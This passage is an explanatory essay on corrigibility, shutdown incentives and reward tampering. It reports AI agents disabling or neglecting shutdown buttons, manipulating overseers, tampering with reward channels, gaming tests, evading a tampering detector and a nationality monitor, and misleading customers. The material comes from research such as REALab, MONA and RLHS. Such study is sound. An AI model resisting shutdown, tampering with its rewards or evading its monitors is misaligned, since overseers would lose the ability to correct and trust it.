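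No fixed number will stay right for long, because the value of normal operation changes with the agent's circumstances. If an agent is indifferent to the button in the morning and wins the lottery at noon, it then has more to lose by shutting down.

### Compensating the agent

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed adjusting the number automatically. LessWrong's entry *Utility indifference* credits his technical report with the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem, though it adds that the proposal didn't succeed. The version that Soares and colleagues analyse adds a compensation term, f, to the score the agent gets when someone presses the button:

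utility if nobody presses = U_N

utility if somebody presses = U_S + f

f = (expected U_N if nobody presses) − (expected U_S if somebody presses)

The agent recalculates f for each action it considers, so it expects the same total with or without a press. The equivalent for the chess agent with the faulty function would be an extra reward of 2.7 if the repair goes ahead. It would then expect a total of 6 either way and would not give up any reward to stop the designer.

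Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when it sees that someone has pressed the button, and that until then it acts exactly like an agent that maximises U_N and believes nobody will ever press it. But such an agent has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy construction machinery, and a version that halts safely on a shutdown command would take slightly longer to write. The agent won't write that version, because if a runaway crane would lower its expected U_S by 100, f rises by 100 and cancels the loss. It would also remove the part of its own code that responds to the button if doing so made it even slightly better at normal operation.

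Soares and colleagues call a second failure "managing the news". Suppose a coin is about to land, and U_N gives 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected U_N without a press is 10. The compensation matches that figure, so the agent expects 10 whichever way the coin lands, and it builds the arm. In a more serious case, the agent might commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that someone will shut it down.

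They think the second failure might be fixable if the agent reasoned about what would happen without a press, instead of treating the absence of a press as evidence about the coin. An agent that ignores time-inconsistency does something like this when the button works by replacing its function. It plans as if it will keep its present function whatever happens, so it still gives tails a 50% chance and a score of 0, and it gains nothing from the arm. It would still neglect the crane's software, because it never expects to follow a shutdown command.

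That first failure is harder to fix because it follows from the compensation itself. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids it but leads the agent to act on incorrect beliefs and take bad gambles. They also notice a conflict between two of their requirements. An agent that spends effort on keeping its successors obedient is no longer simply maximising U_N, and it isn't clear how much effort that should be.

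Checking the successors is difficult too. No general procedure can determine whether any given program an agent might write will always obey a shutdown command, just as none can determine whether any given program will eventually halt. It is possible in principle to check a fixed number of steps if the computation in each step is limited.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) instead proposes an AI that wants to be shut down. Such an AI has an incentive to provoke its programmers into pressing the button, as in the bottom row of the table, but the paper argues that the proposal can overcome this problem.

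Compensation doesn't make the agent judge by the later standard. The chess agent still ranks the repaired function below the faulty one. The compensation only makes it indifferent to the repair, so it has no reason to point out a bug that its designer has missed. To have such a reason, it would need to treat the designer's correction as information about what its goal should have been all along.

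### Learning what to value

In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that does treat its goal as something to find out. It starts with several candidate utility functions and a probability for each, and its experience changes the probabilities. To choose an action, it imagines each history that might follow and scores it by the functions that the history would support:

value of an action = sum over histories h of [probability of h given the action] × [sum over functions U of (probability of U given h) × U(h)]

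The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains the proposal with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. The drone can check where the customer is. Suppose a delivery to the right place is worth 1, one to the wrong place is worth 0, and checking subtracts 0.1.

The drone's present function is an even mixture of "deliver to the home" and "deliver to the workplace", so it scores any delivery at 0.5. Under this function, checking first scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is worse than guessing. Under the function the drone will have after checking, the same plan scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The drone therefore has a reason to learn where the customer is only if it judges the plan by the later function.

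A defender of present values has a good reply to this example, which seems to clearly favor after-action evaluation. The designer could have given the drone a single fixed function from the start, which returns 1 if the sandwich reaches the customer. Checking is also worth 0.9 under that function. The same reply works for Dewey's agent in general. As the post points out, if the history determines which functions apply, and those functions score the history, the whole calculation is one fixed utility function of the history.

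The rule that determines which evidence supports which function stays fixed. Dewey's agent has this rule from the start and scores every future it imagines by what the history supports under the rule. It gains nothing by typing the command that installs "return 1", because having "return 1" in memory isn't evidence that every chess position is a win.

How safe this is depends on the rule. In the post's example, an AI flags pictures of the digit 9, learns from people what counts as a 9, and could press a magic button that rewrites their brains. If the rule accepts whatever people say, the AI would have a reason to press the button and make them approve of everything it flags. The post suggests that the AI plan with a model in which its actions can't affect how its values get updated. That model would be false, but an AI planning with it would have no reason to press the button.

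*Value learners & wireheading* also warns that the scheme works badly when an agent can only approximate it. An agent that looks ten steps ahead wants its plan for those ten steps to succeed. On the next step, its successor will also look ten steps ahead, and may sacrifice part of the plan to do better on the eleventh step. The agent therefore has a reason to make its successor look only nine steps ahead, then eight, and so on.

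Decision theorists have started to study changes of value directly. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) set out to extend the standard theory, which they note allows for uncertainty about facts but assumes fixed values.

### Rigging the lesson

An agent that scores its actions by whatever standard it ends up learning may try to steer its learning towards a standard that scores them well. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when this is a problem for some types of agents and gave an example of an indifferent agent that avoids it. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) defined two properties that a learning process should have.

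A process for learning a reward function is *unriggable* if nothing the agent does can change the reward function it ends up with, averaged over the possible outcomes. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that weighs evidence honestly can't expect it to move its beliefs in a direction chosen beforehand.

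Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and accepts the answer as final. Banking is the easier career, so the child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker after learning to value banking, but 1 for becoming a doctor after learning to value medicine. Whether the child is really learning depends on what the parents would say.

| What the child expects | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
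|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

When the parents agree, there is a fact to discover, and it doesn't matter which parent the child asks. But if the child knows that they disagree, it chooses its own career by choosing which parent to ask, and it asks the mother because that gives it 10 rather than 1.

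Now add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career the child ends up valuing. Asking her still gives 10 − 1 = 9, against 1 for asking the father, so the child still asks her. But this choice is worse by both of the reward functions in question:

| | Score by the banker function | Score by the doctor function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

The child loses a point by both standards to decide which one will apply. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. For any riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy includes such a sacrifice.

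An agent can still abuse an unriggable process if it can influence the process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can change the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins instead. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make this change, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

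Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid world based on the career example. Money lies one step to the north and a stethoscope one step to the south, the parents stand at either end of the row, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. Until an agent asks a parent, it gives each career a 50% chance of being the right one. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". The agent can predict this answer, but the answer counts only once it has asked, so it learns never to ask. It walks straight to the money, for which it expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, although its reward is −0.1 by the doctor function.

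Their remedy is to tie the reward function to what would have happened if the agent had followed some fixed policy. They illustrate this with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in the envelope in an hour's time can write in an easy one itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to maximise the function someone would have written had nobody turned it on, because its own note is not evidence of what that function would have been.

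In the grid world, the fixed policy was to walk over and ask the mother, so the right career was whichever she would name. When both parents would say "doctor", this agent went directly to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it went directly to the money and earned 9.9. The ordinary agent first took a detour to hear the mother's answer, so it earned only 9.5.

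Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process that people can modify while it is running will be riggable. To make it uninfluenceable, the designers must settle the rule in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Corrigibility was meant to make this kind of advance specification less critical. But being able to fix the rule later gives the agent something to manipulate, so designers who want to prevent that have to get the rule right the first time. The difficulty is greatest when the lesson comes from people's feedback on the agent's own behaviour.

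### Choosing a life that will change one's values

People also make choices that will change what they want. Pettigrew (2018) opens *Choosing for Changing Selves* with his own decision about whether to adopt a child. He dislikes the prospect of having less time for his friends as a parent, but he has watched friends become parents and come to value time with their child more. Under the usual theory, he should decide by what he values, but the theory doesn't specify whether that means his values now or later.

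One of his examples is Aneri, who must choose between working as a conservation officer and joining the police. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. Conservation work leaves some room for self-direction and would suit her well as she is now, while police work leaves very little and would frustrate her. But police work would probably lead her to value conformity more than she does now, and it would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her at present. Put into invented numbers, it might look like this:

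| | Score by her present values | Score by the values she would have in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Police | 0.40 | 0.72 |

She should join the police if we judge each career by the values it would give her, because she would gain 0.02. But by her present values, she would lose 0.30.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit questioned the view that we should give equal weight to all parts of our own lives. This view lets me favour myself over other people but forbids me to favour my present self over my later ones. Parfit argued that this is an awkward halfway position, because if reasons can depend on who has them, they might also depend on when. He took seriously the alternative that what I have most reason to do depends on what I want now, though he thought some desires might be irrational in themselves.

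*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land in several years and wants to give it to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. In middle age, he asks. It is at least plausible that he can't release her from the promise, because she made it to someone he no longer is. The paper treats personal identity as a matter of connections that vary in degree, and weaker connections can make past commitments less binding. The older man may therefore have less authority over the promise, and the younger man less right to bind him.

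Past desires raise a similar difficulty. If future values should count, perhaps past ones should too. Pettigrew's character Blandine spent years wanting to be a musician, then lost interest and took up physics. Few people would tell her to join a band for the sake of her former self. That might favour present values, or it might mean only that values stop counting once nobody holds them. On the second reading, Aneri's future values could still count, because she would hold them if she joined the police.

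Pettigrew answers that a person should choose somewhat as a group does. In a later account of the book, he describes himself as a collective of selves with different values. For each option, he takes a weighted average of the scores that his past, present and future selves would give it, then chooses the option with the highest expected average. This requires a common scale for the selves' scores, which an agent that swaps utility functions lacks. Pettigrew discusses several ways to construct such a scale.

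On this view, rationality permits people to judge by their present preferences but doesn't require it. *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) explains that the theory requires only that the weights given to a person's different selves add up to one, so a person may put all the weight on their present self. Pettigrew thinks some weights are more reasonable than others, and he gives more weight to selves whose values are closer to the chooser's own. That protects a person from drifting into whatever outlook is easiest to satisfy.

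Burri objects that giving more weight to present values can favour the wrong self. Pettigrew's Fernando can make a binding choice to give a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that when he retires he will want the money for himself (in the published book, for portraits of himself and his pets). Giving more weight to his present values leads him to choose charity. But Burri imagines a Fernanda who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. The same weighting leads her to commit the money to the portraits, even though it seems reasonable to think her later values are morally better.

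### A pill that makes one content with anything

Suppose a pill would make you fully content with whatever happened to you, but you would then neglect nearly everything you care about now. This is Heinisch's version of the Simpleton Gambit with a person in place of the agent. If we reuse the chess agent's scores, life without the pill scores 0.6 by anyone's standards, while life with it scores 0.1 by your present values and 1 by your later ones.

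In Pettigrew's theory, the answer depends on the weights. If your present self has weight w and your later selves share the rest, the pill scores 0.1w + (1 − w), which is more than 0.6 whenever w is below 4/9. If you count as ten selves with equal weights, one present and nine future, the pill scores 0.91 and you should take it. Pettigrew recognises that equal weights often favour whichever option gives you values that match the world you end up in. Giving less weight to selves that are distant from your present one can reverse the result, because a self that is content with anything is more distant than most.

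The philosopher Simon Goldstein shows in a draft paper that the same arithmetic applies to machines. He imagines an AI that has made 500 paperclips and values each at 1. It can keep its goal and make 500 more, or accept a new goal under which staples are worth 10 each and make 500 staples.

| | Present function | Future function | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
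| Switch to staples | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

An AI that judges by its present function refuses to switch, while one that averages its present and later functions accepts. Goldstein therefore suggests averaging to make an AI corrigible. But he recognises that the AI would have the same reason to give itself a more generous function, or to manipulate people into giving it one. The AI accepts the staples because the later function assigns bigger numbers, so it would also accept a bad goal with big numbers and refuse a good one with small numbers.

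Goldstein offers two remedies. One follows Pettigrew and gives extravagant new functions less weight. The AI in the table becomes indifferent when its present function has a weight of about 0.89, or about 0.99 if staples were worth 100 each. The other remedy counts a future function only if changing to it takes little effort, in the hope that humans can make approved changes easy and unapproved ones hard. He admits that this won't work if the AI can rewrite itself easily, and the chess agent only has to type one command.

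Parfit would probably not have thought that future contentment was enough to justify taking the pill. If my reasons depend on what I want now, I have reason to take it only if I already want contentment enough to accept its drawbacks. His view of identity raises another doubt, since the pill might leave so few psychological connections between the person who takes it and the person who enjoys it that the benefit goes largely to someone else.

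Jon Elster, a social and political theorist, questioned how much a person's contentment proves. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what is available without the person intending it. He used it against the utilitarian idea that a good society satisfies as many wants as possible. If people stop wanting what they can't have, their satisfaction doesn't show that they have been treated well. Someone who takes the pill on purpose differs from the fox, and Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from deliberate attempts to reshape one's own character. But the contentment that follows would still be poor evidence of a good life, because the pill would have produced it in any life.

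The same problem affects people who try to influence others for their own good. A common test of a nudge, such as a default option that steers people towards a pension, is whether the people nudged judge that it made them better off. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew discusses Paul and Sunstein's worry about this test, which is that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

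### Evidence or choice

The drone and the person who takes the pill both judge by a later standard, but only the drone's standard depends on the facts. If the customer had been at work instead of at home, the drone would have ended up wanting to go there. The pill makes its taker approve of everything, so the approval is no evidence of whether taking it was a good idea. Uninfluenceable learning makes this difference precise. A later function deserves weight when it depends on facts the agent can only discover, but not merely because the agent picked it, whether by typing a command or by choosing which parent to ask.

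If the chess agent leaves its designer alone and the designer changes the reward function, the new function reflects what the designer has noticed about the old one, and a sensible agent would treat it as evidence. If the agent has talked the designer into an easier function, the change reflects the agent's choice. Even an agent that accepts corrections as evidence needs a sound rule for interpreting them. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that is uncertain about its goal but has been told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It would accept evidence about how to satisfy people, but nothing it could observe would count as evidence that satisfaction was the wrong goal.

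So an agent can defer to a later standard and still judge actions before taking them, if its present function already gives weight to the right kind of evidence. But the agent can't use evidence to choose its first rule for weighing evidence, and if that rule is wrong, the original problem of repair returns.

With people, it is often hard to tell which kind of change has taken place. Pettigrew gives the example of Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceives now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer around the age of forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. She knows she will love the child she has if she doesn't wait, and be glad she had that child and not another. But she would presumably love the later child just as much, so her future gladness gives her no reason to conceive now.

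Elster suggested a test that can help in other cases, which is to see whether a preference lasts when circumstances change. One that has merely adapted to circumstances tends to reverse when they do, whereas one that comes from experience tends to last. If the fox found a ladder and the grapes looked sweet to him again, his earlier opinion was no evidence of how they tasted. A fox who had tasted them and found them sour would still think so after finding a ladder.

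Pettigrew's example of Cheragh is a harder case. She knows that if she writes her novel, her literary standards will rise and she will regret writing it, but if she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. The higher standards might come from learning what good prose requires, which would give her a reason to defer to them now, or they might only be a change of taste caused by years of looking at her own sentences. Similarly, becoming a parent may teach someone what it is like to care for a child and also attach them to a life they would once have turned down, and they may never be able to separate the two effects.

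## When someone else does the judging

In practice, a person or another program often scores an agent's actions. Suppose a coach types a rating for each of the chess agent's moves, and the agent's utility function always returns the rating it receives. Before-action and after-action evaluation then agree, as they did for Bob and his button, but it still matters whether the coach rates a move before or after it has had its effects.

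### How an action can corrupt its own verdict

Suppose the coach would give a good knight move 0.6. The agent can also type a command that makes the rating form add 1 to whatever the coach enters. The coach rates this command 0, but only after the agent has typed it, so the agent receives 1. An agent that learns from these ratings will learn to type the command. If the coach had rated both proposals before the agent carried either out, the command would have scored 0 and the knight move 0.6.

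Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, describe the problem with a corruption function, c:

rating received = c(state after the action, what the agent asked about, true rating)

An action helps bring about the state that follows it, so an action judged afterwards can affect its own rating, sometimes by changing the judge. In one example, a personal assistant gets its user hooked on addictive games. The user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, so the ratings go up, although the user might not have endorsed this at the start.

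A judge who simply makes mistakes is easier to deal with. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) uses an automated judge to decide whether an agent has completed a computer task, and treats the judge's errors as noise. It draws on earlier work showing that a learner with a good estimate of how the errors arise can correct for them on average. But that estimate can become wrong if the agent learns to produce screens that the judge misreads.

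An agent whose proposals are rated before it acts can still influence its score in two ways. It can describe a proposal misleadingly, or it can use one action to corrupt the ratings of later ones.

### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that chooses its actions solely by how a judge would rate them. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* calls the agent Arthur and the judge Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur doesn't pursue any distant goal, so his actions serve long-term ends only if Hugh's ratings take those ends into account.

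Hugh doesn't have to rate every action, because Arthur predicts how he would rate it. This lets one person oversee many agents. Because the approval is hypothetical, a designer has to specify which version of Hugh gives it. Suppose Arthur could drug Hugh so that he approved of everything. If Arthur wanted the ratings Hugh would give tomorrow, he would have a reason to drug him. If Arthur went by how Hugh would rate the plan today, he would presumably expect a very low rating.

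The forum comment *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* describes the kind of approval Christiano had in mind as what a person would want to happen in the near term if they had a long time to think about it. It uses the chess program AlphaZero as an analogy. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win, its short-term preference is the move its neural network outputs immediately, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it chooses after a long search.

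Arthur's decisions can't be better than the weaker of Arthur and Hugh can recognise. If Arthur sees that giving up his queen would win a chess game twenty moves later, but Hugh would still think the move a blunder after long study, Arthur won't make it.

One objection is that Arthur is still maximising something, so he might look for ways to trick Hugh into approving. IssaRice's personal notes, *Possibility of act-based agents*, give Christiano's reply, which is to apply approval to the agent's internal reasoning too. If Arthur chose each step of his reasoning by Hugh's approval, he would not look for tricks, because Hugh would not approve of the search. The notes also raise a harder objection, that the best way to predict Hugh might involve creating a goal-directed process inside Arthur, which could eventually take over. A later post, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*,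 warns that the whole idea sounds much simpler than it is.

### Learning about one thing while doing another

To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur needs examples of them, which his own actions could corrupt. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies how badly learning can go wrong when feedback is corrupted. In one of its examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

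The measure of failure here is regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than it would if it knew the true rewards. If there are no limits on how rewards can be corrupted, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the highest regret possible. The robot, for example, can't tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes. An agent that treats the reward it observes only as evidence of the true reward can still lose nearly all the true reward it could have had, even in worlds with many good states and few corrupt ones.

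Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues argue that the difficulty arises because an ordinary learner finds out a state's reward only while in that state. The robot's only information about the shower's reward comes from the faulty sensor in the shower, so nothing contradicts the sensor. They propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while in another. This feedback can come from a supervisor's demonstrations, stories, or a careful human evaluation of a situation.

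For example, if at most one room gives the robot false information, the robot can collect reports about the shower in three rooms and trust the value that at least two reports agree on. The longer version of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* includes a theorem on when an agent with decoupled feedback can learn the true reward, given a limit on how many states are corrupt.

### Decoupled approval, step by step

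Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, apply the same idea to actions. They start from a scheme in which the agent describes each action to a supervisor and waits for a rating before acting. The rating arrives before the action can corrupt it, but the supervisor has to keep up with every step. Their own method gets a similar benefit without the wait, by asking about one action while taking another:

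1. The agent observes the current state, s.
2. It draws two actions from its policy, independently of each other. It will execute one, a, and ask about the other, k.
3. It executes a, which may corrupt the ratings.
4. It receives a rating of k.
5. It adjusts its policy to make k more likely in state s, with a bigger adjustment for a higher rating. A negative rating makes k less likely.

The last step has the formula

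new θ = θ + α × (rating received for k) × ∇ log π(k | s)

Here θ are the numbers that determine the policy, α is the size of the adjustment, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction to change θ to make k more likely. If k always equaled a, this would be a standard learning algorithm.

The guarantee assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the rating whichever action the agent asks about. The amount can depend on the state that a brings about, but not on k. The command that adds 1 to every rating meets this condition. Suppose the chess agent currently has an even chance of choosing the knight move or the command:

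| Action executed | Rating received for the knight move | Rating received for the command |
|---|---|---|
| Knight move | 0.6 | 0 |
| Command | 1.6 | 1 |
| Average | 1.1 | 0.5 |

An ordinary learner gets feedback only on the action it has just taken. It receives 0.6 for the knight move and 1 for the command, so it learns to type the command. A decoupled learner encounters all four cases equally often. Typing the command raises the average feedback for both actions by 0.5, so the knight move still averages 0.6 more than the command, and the agent learns to play chess.

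Uesato and colleagues prove this for any policy. Because the agent draws a and k independently, the average effect of the corruption on θ is the average amount added multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(k | s). The second average is always zero. The probabilities of the actions must add up to 1, so making one more likely makes others less likely, and the adjustments cancel on average. So the corruption doesn't change the average update, although a single update can still go the wrong way.

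The assumption fails if an action can raise its own rating without raising those of other actions. Suppose the command adds 2 only to its own rating. If the agent executes it with probability p, the command's average rating is 2p, compared with 0.6 for the knight move. The agent still learns to prefer the knight move if p is below 30%, but the command if p is above 30%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can handle such actions as long as the agent rarely selects them, but leave a careful investigation to future work.

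Decoupling also makes the judge's job harder, since the judge must work out what would have followed from an action the agent didn't take.

### The REALab tests

The same group at DeepMind built REALab, a simulated 3D world, to see whether learning agents would tamper given the chance. The agent gets feedback through pairs of blocks, with the distance between them representing a number. It can push the blocks or carry them away. Moving one block distorts the next reading, while moving the other distorts all later readings.

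In the main task, small apples were worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 lay behind a door, which opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to gather the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if a reading differed from the true value by more than 10 at any point.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
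|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went to the blocks and mostly ignored the apples. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, which the agents maximised one step at a time. An agent trained this way had no reason to seek out the blocks, but it picked them up if it came across them while gathering apples. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of the agent trained on secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from tampering and presumably disturbed the blocks by accident. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

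The penalty failed even though its detector caught every episode of tampering by a separate standard agent. The agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

In these tests, the approval came from a neural network rather than from human judges. The researchers had already trained the network on the true rewards, so its ratings accounted well for long-term consequences. Each result is an average of only two training runs, and the standard agent's rate of tampering varied by 20% between runs. The experiments show that the method can work when the judge is good, but they don't test what happens when the judge is often wrong.

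### MONA: approval without outcomes

The REALab agent that picked up blocks on its way was exploiting an opportunity it had come across. An agent trained over many steps can also create opportunities, by using an early action to make a later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this a multi-step reward hack if at least two of the steps are needed together and neither is enough alone. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Their method changes what training rewards at each step, i:

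ordinary reinforcement learning: rewardᵢ + γ × rewardᵢ₊₁ + γ² × rewardᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA: rewardᵢ + (overseer's approval of action i)

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will improve future prospects. A MONA agent can therefore learn to prepare for a later success, but only if the overseer can see how the preparation would help. The agent gets no credit for what actually happens later, so it has no reason to set up a hack for a future step. It still has a reason to manipulate the overseer's opinion of its current action.

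Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made it easy to write code that passed. It earned a high reward for code that did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better code. The researchers had prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they think this affected how it learned.

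In the second environment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only its rewritten text. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through tone. In one case, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with more doubt, and its decisions matched the tone. Changing only the nationality on an application greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but made no difference to the MONA agent, which scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

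The third environment was a small grid world with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one block into the hole, which earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode as soon as the camera detected it. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's forecasts, the agent had to plan over more steps to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they found a planning length that worked without leading to the hack.

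They also tried an auction in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents tried colluding but didn't settle on it, so this test couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented collusion.

### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, because it isn't maximising the total. How much this matters depends on the overseer's forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the forecasts are perfect. It does at least as well as an expert if the forecasts are based on how that expert would continue.

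The main loss is good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to learn a move like that. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose bad behaviour they thought developers could still notice and fix. They expected it to become useful for much more capable systems.

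MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer.

The benefit disappears if approval depends on outcomes. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers based approval of the rewritten application on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made. The agent still optimised one step at a time, but it learned to sway the fixed model through the tone of its summary, so nationality affected the decisions again. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its results.

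### When a forecast rewards a misleading answer

In another paper from the same month, *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a serious problem with relying on what seems good to a judge. They studied chatbots trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method in which a model learns to give answers that people rate highly. People usually rate an answer right after they get it, before anyone has acted on it, so the rating depends on their forecast of how useful the advice will be, and the chatbot can influence that forecast.

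In the paper's main example, a chatbot advises a customer who can't see the details of three products. The customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three has it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings says that two of them do. The false claim pleases the customer at first but leads to a bad purchase.

Their alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, asks for the rating later. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. Another model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television turned out to have 8K resolution, and the evaluator rates the chatbot with that knowledge. The difference is in whose beliefs determine the expected outcome:

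foresight value = expected utility, given what the customer believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected utility, given a world model that has not read the conversation

The chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the customer too optimistic. It can't raise the hindsight value this way, because nothing it says can change how the world model represents the television.

Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by its true utility to the customer. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A product with the feature scored 1 if it was the cheapest that had it, and less if the customer paid more than necessary. After training the chatbots, the researchers tested them on simulated customers and on 200 people recruited online.

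| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: true utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

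People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought. This is strong evidence that an immediate rating can miss a large difference in the quality of advice. But the study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and people chose from a few fixed questions instead of chatting freely. Its base model and training method also differed from those of the simulated test in the table.

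The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. True utility was still 0.12 when the small model behind the chatbot also simulated the outcomes, compared with 0.18 when a model ten times its size simulated them. An inaccurate simulation makes some ratings wrong, but the chatbot can't make the errors favour its own answers.

### Why both findings can hold

MONA's experiments are evidence against judging by outcomes, while RLHS is evidence for it. Both findings can be right because the agents could corrupt different things. In RLHS, the shopping chatbot could mislead the customer but couldn't change a television's resolution, so the outcome was a sound basis for judgment. In MONA's tasks, the agent could get a good result without doing good work, for instance by writing easy tests or blocking the camera. An overseer who judged only the current step was harder to fool, because the hack needed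 a later step to succeed.

| | The agent can't mislead the judge's forecast | The agent can mislead the judge's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't corrupt the outcome | Either kind of rating can work | Rate after the outcome (RLHS) |
| The agent can corrupt the outcome | Rate before the outcome (MONA) | Neither is enough alone |

The loan task also belongs in the bottom row, though the agent didn't falsify the outcome. Discrimination by nationality counted as correct in the data, so a judge who went by results would have rewarded it.

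Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS and class misleading a customer as a single-step hack. They argue that for future superhuman systems it is safer to keep approval based on foresight and deal with single-step hacks in other ways. They suggest scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people evaluate work they would struggle to judge unaided. The plan depends on these methods working, because a MONA agent still has a reason to mislead its overseer about each step. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHS is limited too, because a simple simulation may not capture a long process with many stages.

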